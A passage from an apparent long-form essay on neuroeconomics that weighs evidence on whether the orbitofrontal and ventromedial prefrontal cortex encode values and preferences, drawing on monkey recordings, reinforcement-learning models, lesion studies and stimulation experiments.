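The researchers checked several other explanations. Eight of the 33 participants seemed to change how they chose partway through, which would look inconsistent even if their choices were consistent before and after the change, so the researchers recalculated the measure within blocks of 27 choices. They also tried a different utility function. The result held in both cases. Because imprecise pointer movements can also produce contradictory choices, participants did extra tasks in which they only had to move the pointer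 to a given spot. In 9.5 percent of trials, people put more tokens in the more expensive account, which makes no sense when the accounts are equally likely to pay. This fell to 1.8 percent when the researchers allowed a small margin of error.

If Kurtz-David and colleagues are right about the cause, the inconsistent choices may not have been mistakes. Suppose the value of an option fluctuates in someone's brain. On each trial she may choose whatever has the highest value at that moment, and the contradiction appears only when somebody compares the trials. Ke's question about whether a person errs or her tastes vary then applies to the brain's valuations too. To call one of her choices a mistake, an observer has to decide that her average valuation is what she really wants and that the momentary one is noise.

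Shi and colleagues found a case in which monkeys' choices seem to differ from their valuations. Two monkeys chose between juices over 241 sessions, sometimes seeing both offers together and sometimes one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys favoured the second. A monkey might need 4.5 drops of Kool-Aid to give up a drop of water if the water came second, but only 3.5 if the Kool-Aid came second. Two explanations predict the same choices. A juice may have been worth more to the monkey when it came second, which would make choosing it sensible, or its value may have stayed the same and the monkey may have compared the two offers badly.

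When monkeys chose between two juices offered one after the other, they tended to favour the second. This bias did not appear in the signals of offer value cells, but it did appear in the activity of cells involved in comparing the two offers. The monkeys' choices were also more erratic when offers came in sequence, and this went with weaker offer value signals. A third effect, a bias towards the juice the monkey already preferred, appeared only after the comparison, shortly before the monkey moved its eyes to indicate its choice. Judging by the neural activity, all three effects left the monkeys with less value on average than they could have had.

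Recordings from the OFC are therefore evidence against the first explanation, because a liking for second offers should have shown up in the cells that follow the value of each offer, and it didn't. This argument assumes that the activity of those cells reflects what the monkey wants. Shi and colleagues have good grounds for assuming this, but those grounds themselves depend on choices, because the team identified the cells by comparing their activity with values inferred from choices. An opponent could still say that the monkey's taste for second offers is real and lies in the cells that compare the offers.

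## The argument that the brain does not store values

Shi and colleagues assumed that offer value cells show what each juice is worth to a monkey. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that any cells do this. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), which niplav relies on, they argue that neuroscientists have treated it as an axiom that the brain computes values, though it is a hypothesis.

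### What Hayden and Niv deny

Hayden and Niv deny that the brain represents values and uses them for choice by default. They define a value as a cardinal number for the worth of a particular thing, in a common currency and unaffected by what else is on offer.

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but they think it rarely needs to. People can choose between an orange and a car without assigning values to them. A very thirsty person may take the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere takes the car. Close choices might require a calculation, but people seem to be bad at it. Hayden and Niv mention shoppers who spend so long comparing brands of tuna that, judged by their own wages, the time is worth more than the money they could save. This comparison should be easy if the brain routinely measured time and money on a common scale.

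Hayden and Niv say that someone can know she prefers an orange to an apple without consulting any number in her brain. A brain without values in their sense could still contain rankings, so their paper supports niplav less than it first appears to.

Padoa-Schioppa answered Hayden and Niv in an interview, BJKS Podcast's *89. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*. He agreed that habits, and perhaps many quick rules of thumb, work without values. He rejected two claims he attributed to their paper, that choice never requires valuation and that the neural evidence for values is unconvincing. Hayden and Niv don't make the first claim, at least not in that form. The two sides disagree about how often the brain values things and whether the neural recordings show it doing so.

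### Choosing by rule of thumb

The first argument is that people can choose without assigning values to the options. One rule, the priority heuristic, compares the options on a single feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. It reproduces many known patterns in risky choice, including the Allais paradox. Someone looking for a flat could use a similar rule, taking the cheapest or the one that is better on the most features. In laboratory tasks where people have to uncover information piece by piece, they tend to check one feature across all the options. Someone working out a total value for each option would more naturally finish one option before starting the next.

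The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) go further in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. They argue that people have no universal scale of value, only narrower ones that suit particular purposes. In their example, a university has to choose between two candidates, one with a research score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other with 40 and 7. A selector can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but on their view there is no further scale on which to compare a 22-point lead in research with a 3-point lead in teaching. Walasek and Brown expect a person who combines several such rankings to contradict herself for the same reason Guala's hiring committee does.

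The argument from rules of thumb had already led to a dispute about how monkeys choose between drinks. Steven Piantadosi and Hayden had argued that a rule which never computes a total can produce exactly the same choices as one that does. Suppose a monkey's brain gives the flavour of water a score of 4 and the flavour of Kool-Aid a score of 1. It could compute a value for each drink by multiplying the score by the number of drops. It could also compare flavours and amounts separately, and choose only by whichever differs by the larger factor. With one drop of water against six of Kool-Aid, the amounts differ by a factor of six and the scores by a factor of four, so the monkey goes by amount and takes the Kool-Aid. With two drops of Kool-Aid, it goes by flavour and takes the water. With four, the factors are equal and it could take either. The two methods agree for every pair of amounts.

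Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, objected that the scores of 4 and 1 do not belong in a value-free rule. Unlike probabilities, flavours are not larger or smaller than one another, so they can be compared only by how much the chooser likes them, which is subjective value. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, replied that the brain could hold a look-up table with a number for each flavour, and that Padoa-Schioppa's own analysis assigns such numbers to juices.

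Their reply saves the rule but gives up part of the conclusion, because a table that scores water at 4 and Kool-Aid at 1 records how much the monkey likes each of them, drop for drop. The rule only avoids assigning a number to the whole offer, such as "six drops of Kool-Aid". This is awkward for their argument, since the chosen value cells respond about equally to one drop of water and four of Kool-Aid. Such cells are useful for computing totals but not for following the rule.

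Padoa-Schioppa's other objection was about lottery tickets with a price, where the expected gain is the probability of winning times the prize, minus the cost. He thought that no value-free rule could handle the mixture of multiplying and subtracting. Piantadosi and Hayden showed that one can. Suppose the first ticket costs £4 and gives a 60 percent chance of £12, and the second costs £1 and gives a 40 percent chance of £8. Their expected gains are £3.20 and £2.20, so the first is better. The value-free chooser instead takes the average of each feature and half the difference between the tickets:

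| Feature | Average | Half the difference | Half the difference ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Prize | £10 | £2 | 0.2 |
| Cost | £2.50 | £1.50 | 0.6 |

She adds the first two ratios and divides the sum by the third, which gives about 0.67. She compares this with the average cost divided by the product of the average probability and the average prize, which is 2.5/5, or 0.5. Since 0.67 is larger, she correctly chooses the more expensive ticket, without working out what either ticket is worth.

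Piantadosi and Hayden's argument does not require that anyone choose lottery tickets in this way, which seems unlikely. They needed only to show that choices cannot reveal whether the brain computes a value, because different algebra can usually produce the same choices. The remaining evidence comes from recordings of brain activity.

### Signals that follow value without being value

Hayden and Niv's second argument is that the usual method would find "value signals" in almost any brain that makes choices. Researchers estimate value by summarising an animal's choices. Anything that influences those choices will therefore correlate with the estimate, and so will many effects of expecting a reward, including attention, arousal and how vigorously the animal moves. Experimenters try to control for these, but nobody can fully control a monkey's attention.

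A swarm of bees choosing a new home illustrates the problem. Its scouts inspect possible sites, which differ in about twenty ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, does so badly, and signals to the others how good the site seemed. Each site's supporters attract more supporters until one site wins. A researcher who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlate with the value of the sites, although no bee has worked out that value and most of the decision comes from feedback among the bees.

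Padoa-Schioppa accepts much of this. He told the BJKS Podcast that roughly twenty brain areas carry value signals, and that such a signal may serve attention, emotion or learning without contributing to a choice. But he thinks the OFC stands out for the kinds of signals it has. The three types of cells that he and Assad found in 2006 made up about half of more than 900 recorded neurons. Offer value cells look like the input to a decision and chosen juice cells look like its output, and few other areas have both. A general rise in attention would not obviously produce separate cells for the value of apple juice and the value of grape juice. He agrees that correlations can't show whether the monkey uses these signals to choose, and that finding out requires experiments that interfere with the cells.

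### Whether the signal depends on the alternatives

If a neuron's response represents what something is worth, it shouldn't depend on what else is available. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found monkey OFC neurons whose responses did. The monkeys preferred reward A to B, and B to C. The neurons responded weakly to B when the alternative was A and strongly to B when the alternative was C. The response to B alone therefore showed whether B was the better of the two rewards, but not how good it was.

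The standard explanation is that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex adapt to the range of values on offer, so they fire less for an option at the bottom of the range and more for the same option at the top. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the firing reflects a relative preference. The signal would then come too late for the common-currency theory, since the brain must already have compared the options to know which is better. Researchers would still have to find the values that went into that comparison.

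Timing should help distinguish the two explanations. A cell that signals relative preference should change its response as soon as the alternative changes, while a cell that adapts to a range should change gradually, over many trials. The apple juice cells that responded the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water fit the second pattern. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that result but say most findings conflict with it.

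Experiments that present offers one at a time support Hayden and Niv better. In several frontal areas, activity follows the value of the first offer, then the difference between the two offers once the second appears. Even the response to the first offer contains information about how likely the animal is to choose it. They conclude that there may be no pure value signal even when the experimenter separates valuing from comparing. But the brain needs something to subtract in order to compute a difference, and the first offer's signal is a reasonable candidate.

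### Which good it is, or how good it is

Many experiments use only a few options, and Hayden and Niv point out that this makes it easy to mistake neurons that encode an option's identity for neurons that encode its value. Suppose each neuron responds to three juices at three arbitrary rates. Three rates can be ordered in six ways, so by chance about one neuron in six will fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and another one in six will do the reverse. A researcher would report some cells whose firing rises with value, some whose firing falls with it, and a majority with no clear relationship, which is roughly what researchers find in the OFC.

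Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016) trained a computer program to identify the size of a juice offer (0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml) from the activity of groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), and the program did better than chance. Hayden and Niv reply that the activity might have distinguished the four amounts as separate outcomes without representing their numerical order.

This objection is much weaker against the Cambridge group's work on bundles of two drinks, which Hayden and Niv do not discuss. If the neurons coded which bundle was on the screen, the group's computer program should have been able to tell any two bundles apart from their activity, but it failed when the monkey was indifferent between them. We would expect this failure if the neurons coded the monkey's ranking of the bundles. It doesn't show that the code is cardinal, though, since a code for rank alone would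 produce the same result.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, offer another explanation for the mixture of cells. They propose a two-layer network that could produce a value in the brain. Cells in the first layer respond to features of an object, such as the sugar in a cake. Cells in the second combine these features, and a cell elsewhere in the brain computes the value as a weighted sum of the second layer's activity. Some of the weights are negative, so some cells fire less as value rises. For example, one cell might fire at 5 plus the value and another at 15 minus the value. Subtracting the second rate from the first and halving the result gives the value minus 5, which rises and falls exactly with the value, although the total activity of the two cells is always 20.

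Pessiglione and Daunizeau simulated many such networks and kept those whose total activity correlated with value about as weakly as human brain scans do. On average, 52.2 percent of the cells in these networks correlated positively with value, compared with 53.8 percent in earlier recordings from monkeys. The network also explains why researchers can read an object's identity from the orbitofrontal cortex, since the first layer has to represent the object's features.

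Pessiglione and Daunizeau insist that the output is an absolute position on a scale, because people can rate how much they like a single painting with nothing to compare it with. Ratings are some evidence for this, but people may well be comparing the painting with the last one they saw, and the two researchers themselves report that earlier items influence ratings. The network shows that the recordings are compatible with value, but it was built to produce value, so it can't show that the brain does. It also leaves open how the brain learns the weights. If the network is right, the brain works out each value from the object's features when needed, rather than storing a list of values.

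According to a rival theory, the OFC mainly keeps track of the situation. In one test, people saw overlapping images of a face and a house and judged whether one of them was old or young, switching between faces and houses when the age changed. To do this they had to remember things that weren't on the screen, such as the category in the previous trial, and brain scans showed this information in the middle part of the OFC. In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, Barack (2025) reviews the dispute between this task-state theory and the value theory. He observes that each side emphasises some findings and neglects others because each starts from a different idea of what the region computes. Supporters of the task-state theory generally accept value as one part of the brain's description of a situation, and some researchers have proposed that the OFC updates the values attached to situations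 that other areas represent.

Barack's account gives a reason to doubt that one side will simply win the disagreement. A woman who wants to catch a train needs to know both that she is at the corner by the station and what the train is worth to her. Cells that combine these two kinds of information would give some support to both theories.

### The relativity problem

Hayden and Niv's most fundamental argument would apply even to perfect data. Suppose a researcher finds neurons whose firing follows a monkey's choices exactly, and every procedure that changes the choices changes the firing to match. These neurons might encode value, or they might reflect whatever the monkey is inclined to choose, for whatever reason. To tell which, she needs to see what the neurons follow when the monkey's choices depart from what the options are worth to it. She cannot run this test if value never measurably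 departs from choice. If it can depart, she needs a way to define value without relying on choices, and she has none. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because there is no outside reference frame for measuring value.

Hayden and Niv think training experiments show how preference might change while economic value stays the same. In one kind, called cue-approach training, people look at pictures of snacks and press a button when a tone accompanies certain ones. They get no reward for this and learn nothing new about the snacks, yet they later choose the ones paired with the tone more often. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) also changes, which suggests to Hayden and Niv that it follows preference rather than economic value.

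A defender of common-currency values can say that the training made the snacks worth more to these people. To answer this, Hayden and Niv need a notion of worth that the training did not change, perhaps how nourishing the snack is or how much people enjoy eating it. But under their own relativity problem, no one has a measure of worth that is independent of choice, so the training experiments illustrate the problem without solving it.

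Padoa-Schioppa told the BJKS Podcast that values can be measured only through choices, a point on which he agrees with his critics. If someone chooses a glass of water over $100, an observer can't tell whether she made a mistake or is rich and very thirsty. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this difficulty applies to behaviour in general, and it also applies to the brain data.

Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test, based on addition, that a neuron which merely recognised pictures would not be expected to pass. Researchers would show the monkey two pictures that it has never seen together, each promising 0.05 ml of juice. If the neurons represent value as a number, they should respond as they do to a single picture that promises 0.10 ml. Ideally, the response should also stay the same when training makes the monkey choose a picture more often.

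As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test. The amygdala experiment by Grabenhorst and colleagues is related, but it tested how the brain weights rewards by their probability, not whether the brain adds them up.

The addition test is a good one, but passing it wouldn't prove that neurons track value. Two pictures that each signal 0.05 ml of juice signal the same total amount as one that signals 0.10 ml, so neurons that track volume would also pass. A better version would combine different drinks. For example, if a drop of water is worth four drops of Kool-Aid, it could test whether a drop of each produces the same response as five drops of Kool-Aid. But that ratio would again come from the monkey's choices. It would also have to hold for mixtures, and a monkey may like a mixture more or less than its parts.

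### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose that the brain learns directly which actions to take, instead of choosing by comparing values. Their main example is the actor-critic system from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards by trial and error. The critic is the part that estimates how much reward to expect in the present situation, and the actor is the part that holds a tendency towards each action. The actor's tendency towards an action grows when the action brings more reward than the critic estimated, and shrinks when it brings less.

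Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. At first the system acts at random, and the critic learns to predict the average, 2.25 drops. The third and fourth actions exceed this by 0.75, so both become more likely, while the first falls short by 1.25 and the second by 0.25. As the system chooses the better actions more often, the critic's prediction rises towards 3 drops. If the third action has gained a small lead by chance, it keeps the lead, because the fourth no longer yields more than predicted. The actor's weights may end up as 0, 0, 1, 0.

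This system behaves perfectly, since no action yields more than 3 drops. But nobody could read the actions' values from its weights. The fourth action has the same weight as the first, although it yields three times as much, and the weights don't record that the second is better than the first. The critic doesn't have this information either, because it holds only one number for the whole situation.

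Several experiments fit this account. Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update*, scanned people who repeatedly chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Someone learning values should update her estimate of each option from its own result, whereas someone learning only which option to pick can count a win for the rejected option against the chosen one. Both the choices and the signals in the striatum looked more like the second kind of learning. Coddington (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, found that a model that learns actions directly described the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched model that learns values. Some effects of manipulating dopamine were also hard to explain if dopamine drives the learning of values.

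Other results count against this argument. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* reports signals in the striatum consistent with learning action values, at least in people who learned the task well, although one of the main signals fell just short of statistical significance. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports that neurons in several brain areas mostly carried mixed signals. Many followed both the value of an action and the difference in value between two actions, a stand-in for the tendency to choose one of them. Only a small number followed the value of an action alone. A brain that mixes the two signals in the same cells may not rely purely on either method.

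### The less bad loss and the smaller gain

Hayden and Niv also rely on an experiment reported in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015). Twenty-eight people chose between abstract symbols that always came in the same pairs. In some pairs, one symbol won 50 cents three times out of four and the other won it one time in four. In other pairs, the symbols lost 50 cents at those rates. For some pairs, people saw only the result of the symbol they picked, and for others they saw both. Afterwards, they had to say which of two symbols was worth more, sometimes comparing symbols that had never appeared together.

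When people had seen the results for both symbols in each pair during learning, they favoured the symbol that lost one time in four over the symbol that won one time in four, even though the first loses money on average and the second makes money. Policy learning explains this error. People had learned to pick the first symbol over its partner and to avoid the second in a different pair, and a learner who keeps only these tendencies will carry them over to the new choice.

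But Palminteri and colleagues reject that explanation as well. During learning, people picked the best winning symbol and the less bad losing symbol about equally often, so a learner with nothing but tendencies should be indifferent between them. In the final test, people clearly favoured the winning one. They seem to have learned something between values and tendencies. The proposal is that the brain learns the average result for each pair and measures each symbol against it:

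| Symbol | Average result | Average result minus the pair's average |
|---|---|---|
| Wins three times in four | +37.5 cents | +12.5 cents |
| Wins one time in four | +12.5 cents | −12.5 cents |
| Loses one time in four | −12.5 cents | +12.5 cents |
| Loses three times in four | −37.5 cents | −12.5 cents |

Subtracting the pair's average completely, as in the last column, would make the best winning symbol and the less bad losing symbol equal. If the brain learns that average only gradually, the subtraction is incomplete and the winning symbol keeps some of its advantage. In the fitted model, the symbol that won one time in four had a value of −4.8 cents and the one that lost one time in four had a value of +4.9, so their order reversed, as it did in people's answers. Activity in the vmPFC and striatum also fitted these relative values better than absolute ones. *Learning relative values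 in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* describes similar signals in the striatum.

So this experiment is evidence against a fixed common currency, but only weak evidence that the brain does not store values. It also shows how a value signal can mislead an observer about preferences. People in the final test knew that winning 50 cents is better than losing it. An observer who inferred their preferences from the vmPFC would conclude that they liked the losing symbol better, but they had more likely forgotten which pair it came from. No money was at stake in the final test, which may have made people careless, though the instructions told them to answer as if it were.

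### The reward that policy learning needs

The proposal that the brain learns actions directly has a more general weakness. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues that such systems still need values to learn, even if they don't use them when they act. In the juice example, the critic's estimate is a value. This need comes from the goal of maximizing reward, so changing the learning method doesn't remove it.

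Hayden and Niv anticipate part of this. They say their argument is against a number for the worth of a single reward, not against the critic's estimate of all the reward to come. But that estimate has to be based on single rewards. If a monkey sometimes gets juice, sometimes food and sometimes a puff of air in the face, the system has to measure how much better or worse each was than expected, which requires putting them all on one scale. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense, but add that the numbers needn't be as consistent as economic theory requires.

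This is a large concession, because the value they want to remove from the moment of choice returns at the moment of learning. Their alternative can still explain why researchers might fail to find that value in an animal that has finished learning. Padoa-Schioppa, by contrast, argues that values are present in choices made after learning. Barack quotes him as saying that values in economic choice and values in learning theory have "nothing to do with one another" in principle, since the monkeys in his experiments have already learned what the symbols mean. The monkeys also face many combinations of juice amounts, so a separate tendency for each would be inefficient. A system can learn a general rule that covers new amounts, but a rule that weighs the amount of one juice against the amount of another may compute something very like a value as an intermediate step.

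### Whether a tendency to act is a preference

If Hayden and Niv are right that the brain mostly holds tendencies to act, whether it also holds preferences depends on how rich those tendencies are. The actor with weights of 0, 0, 1, 0 has no full ranking of its four actions. If someone blocks the third action, the actor is no more likely to take the fourth than the first. An animal that ranked the options by how much juice they yield would take the fourth.

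The woman on her way to the station is more like that animal. If the road to the left is closed, she will find another way round, and if the trains have stopped, she will look for a bus. A defender of action tendencies can say that she has tendencies for these situations too, but once they are organised well enough around catching the train, it would be unreasonable to deny that she wants to catch it. Neither Guala's view of preferences nor Dietrich and List's requires her brain to store a number. Guala would call her organised disposition a preference whatever mechanism produces it, while Dietrich and List require only that some state of hers plays the right part in producing her behaviour.

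The idea that people construct preferences when they need them is also compatible with their ranking options. Hayden and Niv think the brain may settle many choices by an ad hoc process that starts from the available options. This process can still produce a comparative evaluation, which exists while the person is deciding. Between decisions, the person has only a disposition to produce it, much as a calculator is disposed to give 56 for 7 times 8 without storing the answer. An observer trying to locate the preference would have to look for a process, which runs only under the conditions that trigger it.

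A lack of cardinal values would be a bigger problem for preference utilitarians, because they want to add up fulfilled preferences by strength. The actor's weight of 1 doesn't measure how much better 3 drops are than 2. Choices between gambles might still supply strengths for people who maximise expected utility, but for everyone else, there may be no strengths in the brain for a utilitarian to find.

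### Reading the mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, so it might not apply to someone who could see the whole mechanism. The actor-critic system is a good test of this because its mechanism is completely known. It has one signal for the juice received, another for the juice expected, and four weights.

Knowing this does rule out some explanations, provided that we require the planner and the reward function to correspond to actual parts of the system. One of the degenerate explanations was a planner that ignores rewards and always returns the same policy. Nothing in an actor-critic system corresponds to that planner, since the juice signal changes the weights. Another was a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the system does in each state, but no part of the system contains a list of those actions. If an observer found that the woman's brain had represented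 the station all the way to the park, and that the representation usually guided her turns, the observer would have a good reason to reject the theory that she walks by rote.

But it is an assumption that a planner must match the way the brain is built. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners are rules that connect rewards to behaviour, and their theorem doesn't require those rules to describe the brain. The assumption is sensible, but it can't be derived from behaviour.

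Even with that requirement, the observer has to decide which part of the system represents its preferences. Suppose that after the weights have settled at 0, 0, 1, 0, the fourth action starts to yield 5 drops. The actor never tries it and goes on collecting 3. If the juice signal is the reward, the system is making a mistake and loses 2 drops each time, but if its weights are the reward, it is doing what it most prefers. Both descriptions fit every detail of the mechanism, so measuring every signal in it would not give the observer a reason to favour either one.

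Most people would say the juice signal represents what the system wants, because the system changes its weights to get more juice and never changes the juice to suit its weights. That is a good reason, but it has implausible implications for people. A smoker's brain presumably strengthens the tendency to smoke because nicotine acts on its learning signals. If whatever drives learning is what she wants, she wants to smoke, and her regret after every cigarette is an error. Parfit's addict would also count as wanting her morning injection above almost anything. To avoid these conclusions, the observer has to say that some learning signals represent what a person wants and others interfere with it, which is itself a judgement about what she wants.

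An observer can also reverse the sign, treating the juice signal as a measure of how bad things are and the system as one that strengthens whatever makes things worse. This account describes the same parts connected in the same way. The objection to it rests on our view that a system's goals are the things it learns to bring about, which no recording could confirm.

An observer with full access to the mechanism still needs a normative assumption, but it may be a much simpler one. From behaviour alone, she has to specify how a person errs, perhaps down to how much irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay for chocolate. If she knows the mechanism, she could in principle state one general rule about what makes an internal state a want, apply it to every brain, and work out the errors from the rest of the mechanism. Nobody has yet stated such a rule that handles the smoker correctly. It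 would have to identify the right state in the smoker's brain without relying on what the observer already believes the smoker wants.

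## What brain damage and stimulation do to choice

Recordings and scans show that activity in the OFC and vmPFC follows what people and animals choose, but not whether their choices depend on it. Testing that requires changing the activity and seeing whether the choices change too. In people, researchers study the effects of damage from strokes, burst blood vessels and tumour surgery. In animals, they can change the activity deliberately, by passing a current through a region or silencing its cells for a few seconds.

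Even then, a region can be necessary for choice without containing the preference. The woman who missed her train would struggle to reach the station without her eyes, but her wish to catch the train isn't in her eyes. Control tasks can rule out problems with sight or movement. It is harder to rule out that a region only compares values computed elsewhere, or only tracks which value belongs to which option. Negative results are ambiguous too, because other regions may take over when one is damaged.

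### Patients who contradict themselves

Doctors first suspected that the vmPFC matters for choice because of a few patients, and *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes two of them. Phineas Gage, injured in the nineteenth century, kept his memory but would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old river bed. A later patient known as EVR could spend hours deciding where to eat. He discussed each restaurant's menu and seating plan, drove round to see how busy they were, and still couldn't choose.

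In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah gave patients with vmPFC damage a much simpler task that didn't depend on luck or earlier learning. The patients only had to say which of two famous people, colours or foods they preferred. They contradicted themselves more often than either healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the experiment with 15 patients with vmPFC damage, 8 people with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Each person chose between the fruits in all 66 possible pairs of 12 fruits, then did the same with vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. The researchers ranked the items by how often the person had picked them, and counted each choice that went against the ranking as an error. The vmPFC patients made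 more errors than either other group. They were not significantly worse at judging which of two lines was longer or which of two men was older, so poor eyesight or carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Three of the vmPFC patients had also taken part in the 2007 experiment, but the result held without them.

In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) used GARP, the consistency test illustrated earlier by the shopper choosing coffee and cake. People chose between different amounts of two real snacks, and those with vmPFC damage were more likely to fail the test. This result is not fully independent of the others, because patients with damage confined to this area are rare and seven of Henri-Bhargava's 15 also took part in the snack experiment.

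Camille and colleagues concluded that the region plays a critical role in maximising value. Messimeris and colleagues, who reviewed experiments published since 1990 on groups of such patients, are more cautious. They point out that the inconsistency is small where it appears at all, and that the patients can still make decisions readily. Some researchers also found that patients were more impatient for rewards or took more risks, but others found no difference.

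The review also separates value from pleasure. Activity in the vmPFC rises when people enjoy something, but patients with damage there rated winning money just as pleasant as other people did. Messimeris and colleagues take this to mean that the region encodes pleasure without causing it. The same could be true of preference, so an observer who found a perfect value signal there would still need to check whether preferences change without it.

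### Lost preferences and unsteady ones

A patient who picks apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples might have no preferences among fruit. She might also have consistent preferences that she fails to act on, or preferences that change from one minute to the next, since either would produce the same contradictions.

Henri-Bhargava and colleagues found that the patients took about as long to choose as healthy people and, like them, generally needed more time when the two items were close in their ranking. If all fruit had become equally attractive to the patients, they should have been unusually slow or quick, and close choices should have taken no longer than easy ones. If they had been impulsive, they should have answered before they finished comparing. The researchers concluded that the patients still valued each item when they chose, but that the values fluctuated from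 trial to trial.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested this idea more directly. They studied 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 10 people with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. Each person made choices within three sets: five artworks, five brands of chocolate bar and five gambles. Every pair within each set came up 15 times, usually over two days.

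Their model says that a person always chooses according to some ranking, but that a different ranking may be in force each time. Any ranking that puts X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z. It follows that, however often the ranking changes, the proportions of choices must satisfy

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

If Maurice always chose home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, he would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so no mixture of rankings could explain his choices. One of the patients picked her favourite artwork over her second favourite 60 percent of the time, the second over the third 53 percent, and the first over the third 53 percent. Her score is 0.60 + 0.53 − 0.53 = 0.60, well within the limit of 1, although she must have contradicted herself often.

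Yu and colleagues ran 39 such tests on the patients with vmPFC damage, one for each person and category, and found no significant violations. Healthy people had five significant violations in 60 tests. But the patients' choices were more variable, and in a model of how people accumulate noisy evidence before deciding, extra noise alone accounted for the difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that people need the vmPFC to keep their preferences stable, but not to rank options.

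The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pass easily, so the test can't distinguish a ranking that keeps changing from no ranking. The patient with the 60 percent favourite chose almost at random. Others clearly did have preferences, including one who chose a favourite artwork over two of the others on all 15 occasions.

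It is also unclear whether the damage affected valuation. Yu and colleagues suggest that healthy people may be consistent partly because they remember what they chose before, and the vmPFC is also involved in that kind of memory. If so, the patients' rankings might be as steady as anyone else's, and the patients would only be worse at repeating their earlier choices. Earlier experiments had found inconsistent choices only after vmPFC damage, but the choices that Yu and colleagues showed only once cast doubt on that pattern. Patients with vmPFC damage contradicted their own ranking in about 10 percent of these choices, people with other frontal damage in about 9 percent, and healthy people in about 6 percent.

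Better evidence of a failure to act on a preference comes from an experiment in which people ate one food until they had had enough of it. According to *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017), patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing the actions that earned that food, even though they had learned normally which action earned what and gave normal ratings of how pleasant the food was. They seem to have known that they no longer wanted it much.

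Other patients seem to want different things, and neither noise nor a failure to act explains this well. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) reports on 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people, who could rest or squeeze hard to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. The patients with vmPFC damage were less willing than both other groups to work for the other person, and squeezed less hard when they did. Damage near the midline had this effect, while damage further to the side made people more generous than patients with damage outside the vmPFC. Random fluctuation alone would not easily explain why the direction of the effect depended on where the damage was. But nobody had measured how generous these patients were before their injuries.

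The region may also have a narrower role than valuing things in general. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, tested 12 patients on artificial objects with several features. They argue that the region matters when an object's value depends on how its features combine. A jacket and a pair of trousers can each be attractive but look terrible together, so adding up their separate scores gives the wrong answer. On this account, patients should do fairly well when they can just add up an option's good points, and Messimeris and colleagues report that patients weighed the features of houses normally.

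### Electric currents in the monkey OFC

Brain damage is permanent and rarely follows the borders of a region. Researchers can instead switch on an electric current for half a second while a monkey looks at an offer, and leave it off on the next trial. But neurons for different juices are mixed together in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), so a current that excites the apple juice cells will also excite the grape juice cells next to them.

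Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) found two ways round this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*. In one experiment, the monkeys saw two offers one after the other, and the researchers applied a strong current, of 100 microamps or more, during only one of them. The monkeys' choices shifted towards the other offer.

In the second experiment, both offers appeared together and the current was weaker, at 50 microamps. The researchers relied on OFC cells adapting to the range of values on offer. Suppose the cells for each juice fire between 5 and 25 times a second. If offers of apple juice are worth up to 4 drops and offers of grape juice up to 10, each extra spike per second represents 0.2 drops for apple and 0.5 for grape. A current that adds two spikes a second to all the cells therefore adds 0.4 drops to the apparent value of the apple juice and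 a full drop to that of the grape juice. The monkeys should lean towards the juice with the wider range, and they did. The shift should be larger when the two ranges differ more.

This result is much more specific than a monkey choosing badly because of a shock to its brain. The researchers predicted which juice the stimulation would favor, based on how they thought the cells represent value. The result is hard to explain if those cells have nothing to do with the choice.

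In their published reports, all three referees praised the experiments. Their doubts were mostly about the strong current. One pointed out that it could affect nerve fibres that only pass through the OFC on their way to other regions. The researchers agreed that they couldn't rule this out, but noted that using light to silence the same part of the brain in mice, a method that spares passing fibres, also made choices noisier.

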